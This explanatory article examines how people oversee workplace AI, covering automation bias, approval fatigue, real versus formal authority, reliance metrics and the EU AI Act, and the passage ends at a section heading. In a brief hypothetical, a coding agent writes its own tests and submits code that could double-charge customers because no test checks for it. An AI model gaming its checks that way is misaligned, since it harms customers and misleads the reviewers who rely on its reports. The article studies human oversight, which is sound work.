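# Human control of AI at work: how far to rely on it and how people keep the final say

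## What it means to rely on AI at work and to control it

Human control of AI at work concerns who really decides when software drafts, recommends, ranks or acts and a person is responsible for the result. Engineers and psychologists have studied a version of this problem in cockpits and control rooms for more than forty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Economists have studied a related problem, in which bosses sign what their subordinates give them.

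In one imagined case, an engineer at a payments company asks an AI agent to fix how a service retries failed payments. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. It works overnight and by morning has opened a pull request, a set of proposed changes that joins the company's shared code once somebody approves it. The pull request shows fourteen altered files, a tidy summary and a list of passed tests. The engineer reads the summary, scrolls through the files and merges the change.

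The other case is a manager with two hundred applications for one job. The hiring software scores them all and shows ten names, in order, with a sentence about each. The manager reads the ten, moves one of them down and approves the shortlist.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the AI company's coding agent, describes research agents at the self-driving firm Nuro that run overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by the technology executive Tony Bader, opens with a recruiter and an AI-generated shortlist. In both of these ordinary cases, the company's records will name a person as the one who decided, but it is harder to say whether that person did.

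### Three senses of "intrusive"

Workplace AI has become more intrusive in three ways. First, vendors now build it into ordinary tools, such as the code editor, the inbox and the applicant database. For example, a manager can open the applicant database and find that an AI has already sorted the candidates, without having chosen to consult one.

AI used to only advise, but now it also acts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping recommendation, decision and execution separate, and the two cases show why. The hiring software makes recommendations, while the coding agent had run commands and changed files hours before the engineer saw anything.

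The remaining sense concerns people who may never use the tool. Software that ranks applicants can also rank employees, by logging their activity or scoring their output, and a manager who signs such a rating is judging a colleague. The engineer may use AI and also be rated by it.

In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used AI agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because Gallup samples the whole workforce at random and asks about AI of any kind.

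### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe how a person oversees an AI system. A human *in the loop* approves each decision or action before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches the system act on its own and can step in. A human *over the loop* sets goals and limits and reviews results in aggregate.

The engineer could take any of these roles. They could approve each command before the agent runs it, or let the agent run while they watch the log. Or the engineer's team could decide which parts of the code agents may change, then check each month how many agent-written changes the team had to reverse.

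The labels fit single decisions better than they fit jobs or products. Our engineer was absent when the commands ran overnight but in the loop for the merge. The manager was in the loop for ten candidates and not involved in the decisions on the other 190. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells people little unless it also says which decisions the human sees.

Most technical workers still limit how independently their AI agents act. Stack Overflow reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that 60% block them from making unapproved changes to a system. These figures show how many people keep a role in the agents' work, but not what they do in that role.

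### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Relying on AI at work means acting on its output. This behaviour is easily confused with trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and an engineer with a deadline may merge code from an agent they do not much trust.

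On this account, trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads people to rely on the system where they should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities, and it leads people to reject help they could have had. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

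A person's trust can also be poorly calibrated if it is about right on average but doesn't vary with the task. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. An engineer has this problem if they trust an agent as much to rewrite payment logic as to rename variables.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for how people behave towards automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often because false alarms have taught people to ignore warnings. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation. If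 the hiring manager's employer allows ten minutes for each shortlist, it makes little sense to blame the manager alone for accepting the ranking.

*Appropriate reliance* on AI now usually means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting right output. Researchers can measure all three as rates.

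*Automation bias*, one source of overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of doing one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the engineer overlooks a security hole missing from the agent's summary. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the manager interviews the top-ranked candidate even though the application shows that a required licence is missing.

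In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks: they tracked a target with a joystick, followed their position on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt for six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never followed it.

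The students with the aid performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, so a tool can bias its users and still be worth having. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. That did not stop them from following it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, which clearly separates reliance from trust.

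*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most offices.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Coding agents that ask before each command make it likely. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are harmless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one prompt, partway through the session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early and about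 5% among those who had already answered fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing such prompts with its own automated check, and the testers were not risking their own code. An engineer working on a live payments system might catch more. These caveats explain the decline over a session less easily. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Perhaps people do examine a request when it is rare and substantial, though a plan may also just offer more to object to.

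### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in industrial plants. Nearly every later worry about human oversight repeats some part of her argument.

When a designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, the operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they consist of watching the system and taking over when it fails.

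Vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A more basic problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this task impossible because, if the computer decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

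Taking over is worse, because it happens when something has gone wrong and so demands more skill than ordinary running does. Yet operators' skills deteriorate without use, as does their ability to recall what they know about the process. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

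Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the rare hard cases to a person, who no longer gets the practice needed to handle them. The problem is hard to see at first because the first generation of supervisors learned the work by hand and can rely on that skill for years, but their successors will not have it. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on human training.

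Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, argue that generative AI raises the same problems as earlier automation: failing vigilance, difficult takeovers, loss of skill and automation bias. They argue by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect. Bainbridge's operator might have only seconds to act, whereas an engineer can leave a pull request until after lunch and can usually reverse a bad merge. But the job changes in a similar way. An engineer who used to write twenty small fixes a week, and learned the payments code by doing so, now reads twenty fixes and steps in on the one that the agent could not manage. Whether such engineers lose their skill is an empirical question that a comparison with control rooms cannot settle.

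### Formal and real authority

The psychology explains why a reviewer might miss things, but not when approving something amounts to deciding it. The most useful tool for that second question is a distinction from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have the right to overrule a board, and boards have the right to overrule executives, but both often rubber-stamp the decisions put to them.

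Their model has a superior and a subordinate who choose among projects. (They call the subordinate the "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.) With probability *E* the superior learns what each project is worth and picks the best one, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she knows nothing. If the subordinate has informed himself, which happens with probability *e*, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. That project brings her *αB* on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far her interests and his coincide. Her expected payoff is

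*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed.

In an invented example, *B* is 100, *α* is 0.7, and the subordinate always knows his projects. A superior who informs herself four times in five can expect 94, before accounting for her effort. If overload cuts this to one time in ten, she can expect 73, and the subordinate settles nine decisions in ten, although her formal authority has not changed. Accepting his proposals is still reasonable when she knows so little, since a blind choice of her own would probably turn out worse. Aghion and Tirole list urgency as well as overload among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. They note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it. A reviewer who opens a fourteen-file pull request is in a similar position.

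The model fits AI with two adjustments. First, a ranking program has no career to advance, but *α* still has a meaning because the program's score measures something slightly different from what the manager wants, perhaps resemblance to past hires. Second, the superior in the model always knows when she is uninformed, and a real reviewer may not. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, so a reviewer may well believe they have checked when they have not.

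A person has *decisive control* when their own examined judgment, and not only their signature, determines the outcome. This requires the power to refuse and enough knowledge to refuse for a reason. They can still agree with what is proposed. An informed superior who picks exactly what her subordinate proposed has decided, and so has an engineer who traces the retry logic, finds it sound and merges it. The engineer who only scrolled through the code has little more than formal authority over the merge. The manager may have decisive control over the order of the ten names, but has none over the exclusion of the rest. The World Economic Forum essay describes the same problem with shortlists, where the system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set a default before anyone clicks approve. The essay offers no data, but Aghion and Tirole's model explains the mechanism.

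People don't need decisive control over everything. An engineer who lets an agent choose variable names, for example, gives up nothing of value. People disagree about which decisions humans must keep and how they can keep them. Some hold that a person must make every consequential decision and that AI should only help prepare it. Others would let AI act while people supervise and step in when needed. Still others argue that this is too much for individual reviewers to do, and that control has to come from the limits an organisation sets and the checks it builds around the work.

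## How appropriate reliance is measured and calculated

How far to rely on an AI system depends partly on what a person's review adds to the system's own performance. Researchers can measure this when decisions have right answers. One measure is how often people accept right output and reject wrong output, but this includes many cases where the output didn't influence the decision. If a manager has already decided to turn an applicant down and the hiring software then recommends the same, the manager accepts the advice without relying on it.

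### Switching and keeping

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, remove the coincidences by recording what people think before any advice arrives. A person answers, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. The researchers set aside every case in which the AI merely confirmed the person's first answer, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
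- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Either rate means little without the other. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores the AI scores the reverse.

Suppose a manager checks whether each of 100 job applicants meets the formal requirements, and an auditor later establishes the right answers. The numbers are invented.

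| Manager's first answer | Software's advice | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 |

The manager's relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and their relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. A simple count would show that the manager accepted 72 of the software's 80 right recommendations, although in 60 of those the two already agreed. It would also show overreliance in 13 of the 20 cases where the software was wrong, although in ten of them the manager had made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues think the distinction matters ethically, because it is worse for an AI to lead someone into an error than to fail to prevent one.

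With 79 right answers, the manager did better than they would have done alone (70) but slightly worse than the software alone (80). A person improves on the AI only if they reject more wrong AI answers than right ones. This manager rejected seven wrong answers and eight right ones. Two more correct switches would have brought the manager's score to 81, one more than the software alone.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right half the time. People who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They therefore gave up a right answer 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong one, so on these averages they barely distinguished good advice from bad. The researchers, however, took the 71.9%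 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A group that also saw which words had influenced the AI did a little better, switching to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. People usually do only slightly better than chance on this task, so an engineer who knows the payments code might be much better at telling good advice from bad.

Later experiments confirm that a single score can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without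 them (40.0%), so the gain must have come from accepting more of the right advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them, people had to give an answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that committing to an answer first may itself make people rely less on the AI. This procedure is also rare at work. For example, an engineer who opens a finished pull request has not written their own fix to compare it with.

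### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Both of these measures rely on hindsight. If an AI is right nine times in ten and gives no sign of which answers are wrong, a person who is less accurate alone does best by following it every time. The measures would still count one in ten of those decisions as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

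They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then calculate three scores to set beside the person's actual one:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following either the person's first answers or the AI's, whichever are better on average.
- The *benchmark* is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and chooses between them case by case.
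- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but free to choose in which cases.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could have gained.

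The manager disagreed with the software in 30 cases. Suppose that 20 of these involved conventional CVs, on which the software was right 18 times, and ten involved foreign qualifications, on which the manager was right eight times. An ideal decision-maker would follow the software on all the conventional CVs and the manager on all the foreign qualifications, and would get 26 of the 30 right. Adding the 60 cases that both the manager and the software got right brings the total to 86. The real manager followed the software in only 15 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 15 times would do so only on conventional CVs, and could expect 82 right answers overall. The manager got 79, and so lost four right answers by relying on the software too rarely and three by relying on it in the wrong cases.

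The two losses have different remedies. Telling the manager how accurate the software is might recover some of the four decisions. To recover the other three, the manager would have to learn that the software is weak on foreign qualifications.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People accepted the AI's answers too often, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this overreliance was why explanations had not helped. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, and very little from accepting them too often. This suggests that a company's general warning to trust the AI less may do little good.

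In another experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first led people to follow the AI at a better rate but didn't help them see when it was wrong.

The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard. When every case is different, researchers have no repeated cases from which to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The main method Guo and colleagues used for this problem sets the benchmark at the top of its possible range, which can make people look worse than they are, although a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, and the best anyone can do is follow either the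 person or the AI, whichever is better on average.

### When review improves accuracy

Most workplace review is simpler than these experiments. The AI produces something and a person approves or changes it. Three numbers then determine whether the review makes the results more accurate. The AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. Accuracy after review is

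*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The first term covers correct outputs that survive the review, and the second covers errors that the reviewer puts right. Without review, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, so review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

In this example, a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs, so *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02. These numbers are invented too. The table covers 10,000 outputs from three AI systems.

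| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Accuracy after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 500 | 180 | 93.2% |
| 95% | 250 | 190 | 95.6% |
| 99% | 50 | 198 | 97.5% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but review improves the results of the two weaker systems and worsens those of the best one. At 99% accuracy, there are only 100 errors to catch and 9,900 correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. For this reviewer, the break-even accuracy, *d*/(*d* + *f*), is about 96%. Above that, review would help only if the reviewer caught more of the errors or overturned fewer correct outputs, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on suggests that errors get harder to catch as they become rarer.

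### When review is worth its cost

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true at work. An engineer who wrongly rejects a good change to the retry logic loses an hour or so, while one who merges a bad change may charge thousands of customers twice. So let *L* be the cost of an error that gets through, *W* the cost of a wrong override, and *c* the cost of reviewing one output. Without review, the expected cost of each output is (1 − *a*)*L*. With review it is (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *afW* + *c*. Review is therefore worth its cost if

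(1 − *a*)*dL* > *afW* + *c*.

In the earlier example of an AI that is right 99% of the time, suppose an error costs $10,000, a wrong override $50 and a review $10. Review then prevents $50 of expected loss per output and costs about $11, including the wrong overrides. It saves $39 per output even though it lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.5%, because the mistakes it adds cost far less than the ones it removes. If an error cost $1,000, review would prevent only $5 of loss per output and would not be worth doing.

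Review can be justified even when errors are much rarer than this. If one output in 10,000 contains an error and each error costs $1 million, review again prevents $50 of expected loss for about $11. But this assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors when they are so rare. A reviewer who caught only 5%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command late in a session, would prevent $5 of expected loss for the same $11. The case for reviewing rare disasters therefore depends heavily on the detection rate *d*, and measured rates are often well below one half.

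A company also cannot choose *d* and *f* separately, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to checking tasks, which separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong output from their readiness to reject it. Under the simplest version of that theory, our reviewer could catch about 69% of errors instead of 50% by becoming strict enough to overturn 6% of correct outputs. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, this would cut accuracy after review to about 92.8%, lower than with no review. In the example with $10,000 errors, the same strictness would raise the saving from $39 to about $56 per output. So whether a manager should tell reviewers to be more sceptical depends on what an error costs.

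The burden of review is easy to underestimate. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. When firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The agents made engineers more productive, but review became a bottleneck and the firms' output rose by less than productivity did. In such a firm, *c* includes both the reviewer's time and the delay to everything else in the queue. It makes sense to focus review where errors are most likely or would do the most damage. The engineer's team might read every change to the payment logic and leave renamed variables to automatic tests.

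The result also depends on whose costs go into the calculation. If the manager wrongly overturns a recommendation to interview someone, the employer may lose almost nothing, since other good candidates are available, but the applicant may lose a job. An employer that counts only its own costs could find that careful review of rejections is a waste of money.

### Why impressions are a poor guide

Few people know their own *d* and *f*. They may instead decide how much to rely on a tool based on a feeling that they catch most errors or that the tool saves them time. The best-known evidence against trusting such impressions is about speed, and comes from a randomized trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

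Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

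The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that future tools might well speed up the same people. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why it produced no clear answer. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI probably helped most.

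METR's 2026 follow-up estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the original trial (with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, perhaps by much more than estimated.

A newer pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it does not show how using either compares with working without AI.

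The gap between how much people think AI speeds up their work and its measured effect is still a reason for caution, although the slowdown no longer is. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold. METR knew of no study other than its own 2025 trial that had compared such reports with experimental results for the same people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected.

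People are probably even worse at judging how well they catch errors than at judging their speed. A developer at least notices the hours passing, but a reviewer who approves a bad output may never find out, and so gets no feedback on the errors that *d* is supposed to count. People's own accounts of their reliance are an imperfect guide too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. A company that wants to know *d* and *f* should measure them, for example by planting known errors among real outputs and having colleagues recheck a random sample of both approvals and rejections.

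### What the calculations assume

Any such measurement holds only while the error rates stay the same. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, argue that testers must re-estimate the AI's own success rate whenever the model changes. The effect of human review must be re-estimated too. If an update raises an AI's accuracy from 95% to 99%, the reviewer in the table goes from improving the results to making them worse without doing anything differently. The rates can also shift when the work changes, as when a company starts hiring abroad and its software has to process many more foreign qualifications.

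Assuming that errors are independent is riskier. Two reviewers who each catch half of an AI's errors will together catch three quarters of them if their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. People and AI can also make the same mistakes. The manager in the first example was wrong 30% of the time and the software 20%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about six cases out of 100. They were both wrong in ten, and in those cases choosing between their two answers could not have produced a correct one. An engineer takes a similar risk when they judge an agent's code by tests that the same agent wrote, since one misunderstanding of the task can make both the code and the tests wrong. Planted errors do not solve this problem if they are easier to spot than the AI's real errors.

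All of these measures also require knowing the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied tasks with fixed answers, where a person either accepts or rejects the advice, and that generative AI's output often does not fit this pattern. The engineer may keep half of a pull request and rewrite the rest. The manager can check whether an applicant holds the required licence, but the question of which ten of 200 people to interview has more than one defensible answer. An auditor could count how often the manager departs from the software's ranking, but could not say which departures were mistakes.

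## The view that a person must make every consequential decision

The calculations above treat a reviewer as a means of catching errors, so a sufficiently accurate AI can make the reviewer look like a waste of money. Many people would still want a person to make every consequential decision before it takes effect, though they would let an AI gather facts or suggest an answer. A decision is consequential here if it seriously affects someone's livelihood, rights or safety, or if nobody can undo it.

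### Why it should be a person

One argument for this view is that someone must be accountable for the result. An employer can discipline an engineer and a court can question a manager, but neither can hold a language model to account. A company can pay for damage even if no individual made the decision, but this view also requires someone who knows, while there is still time to stop, that they will be responsible for the outcome.

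In debates about autonomous weapons, a *responsibility gap* arises when a machine does harm and nobody had the knowledge, intention and opportunity that blame requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) warn in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that naming a responsible person does not close the gap. Blaming someone who lacked real control is unfair and may also fail in court.

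Another argument for this view concerns the people affected by the decisions. A rejected applicant can ask a manager why, dispute the answer and perhaps change the manager's mind. Hiring software can list the features that lowered a score, but it cannot defend them as good reasons. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment. A manager meets this condition, having applied for jobs before and probably having to do so again.

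In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that a person must make every consequential decision. People often cannot give a true account of their own reasons, and Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect us better. This is a good reply if an applicant mainly wants an accurate result, but a weaker one if they want somebody to argue with. A person who hears appeals could fill that role, though, without having made the original decision.

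An appeal can't undo permanent damage. The engineer's team can restore an old variable name in a minute, but it can't recall customer records that an agent has sent to the wrong address. Only a check beforehand can prevent that loss. Rejecting a job applicant falls somewhere in between, because the employer can formally reverse the decision but may already have given the job to somebody else.

### Tracking and tracing

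Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the best-known account of what *meaningful human control* requires. They developed it for weapons but intended it to apply more widely. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

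The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. A system passes this test if it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

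*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a similar failure at work. Deliveroo's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. In 2020, a court in Bologna found it unlawful that the system took no account of the reason for an absence.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which everyone means well but nobody is in control. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

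The same thing could happen with the shortlist. The vendor's engineers might know that their software is poor at assessing foreign qualifications but assume that the customer makes the decisions. The manager might know that they are responsible for the shortlist but be unaware of this weakness. The software also fails the tracking condition if it rewards resemblance to past hires, since an excellent applicant with an unusual career would get the same low score as a poor one.

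Whether the coding agent tracks the engineer's reasons depends on how far ahead those reasons look. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents a distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft, and more distant ones. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and fail to track the distant ones. The coding agent may make failed payments retry, exactly as the engineer asked, but write code that charges some customers twice. If none of the tests checks for double charges, the agent might well submit the code whether or not it makes them.

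Responsibility can be traced to choices made before the merge. A drunk driver who can't make sensible choices at the moment of a crash is still responsible for it, because they chose to drink and drive. Likewise, an engineer who gives an agent access to live payment data and goes to bed is responsible for that choice, whatever happens overnight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers therefore have a duty to make this check feasible. A vendor that hides how its ranking works makes it harder for the manager to meet the tracing condition.

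This account only partly supports the view that a person must approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" does not amount to control, which explains why scrolling and clicking are not enough. But they also reject the claim that an operator must always approve each attack shortly before it happens. A highly autonomous system could meet both conditions if its designers, its users and the rules around it were good enough. The case for approving each decision therefore rests partly on the practical argument that today's systems and institutions are not that good, so a person has to supply the missing judgment on the spot.

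### What the EU AI Act requires

European lawmakers have adopted much of this view, but the EU AI Act imposes human oversight duties only on high-risk systems. These include software that filters or evaluates job applicants, and software that monitors workers or informs decisions about their promotion or dismissal. The duties therefore apply to the hiring software and to any system that rates the engineer. Editing payment code does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so the duties don't apply to the overnight merge.

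Article 14 is addressed to the companies that build such systems. In the text that the European Commission publishes, they must supply a system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
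- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop.

The list covers much of the tracing condition and the formal authority to say no, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. The Act comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

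The item about automation bias is probably the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which it is used. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The students in Skitka's study often followed their aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

According to the European Commission's text, Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work, and they must also tell applicants that the system is being used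 on them. "Support" could turn out to be the most useful word here, because a manager with ten minutes per shortlist arguably doesn't have it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Lawmakers said one reason was that technical standards were late. The regulation also keeps an exemption that may matter more than the delay. Systems already in use by that date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that installs hiring software in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never owe these duties. Under the same regulation, companies now only have to take measures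 to support their staff's understanding of AI, instead of having to ensure it.

### When a person's involvement counts

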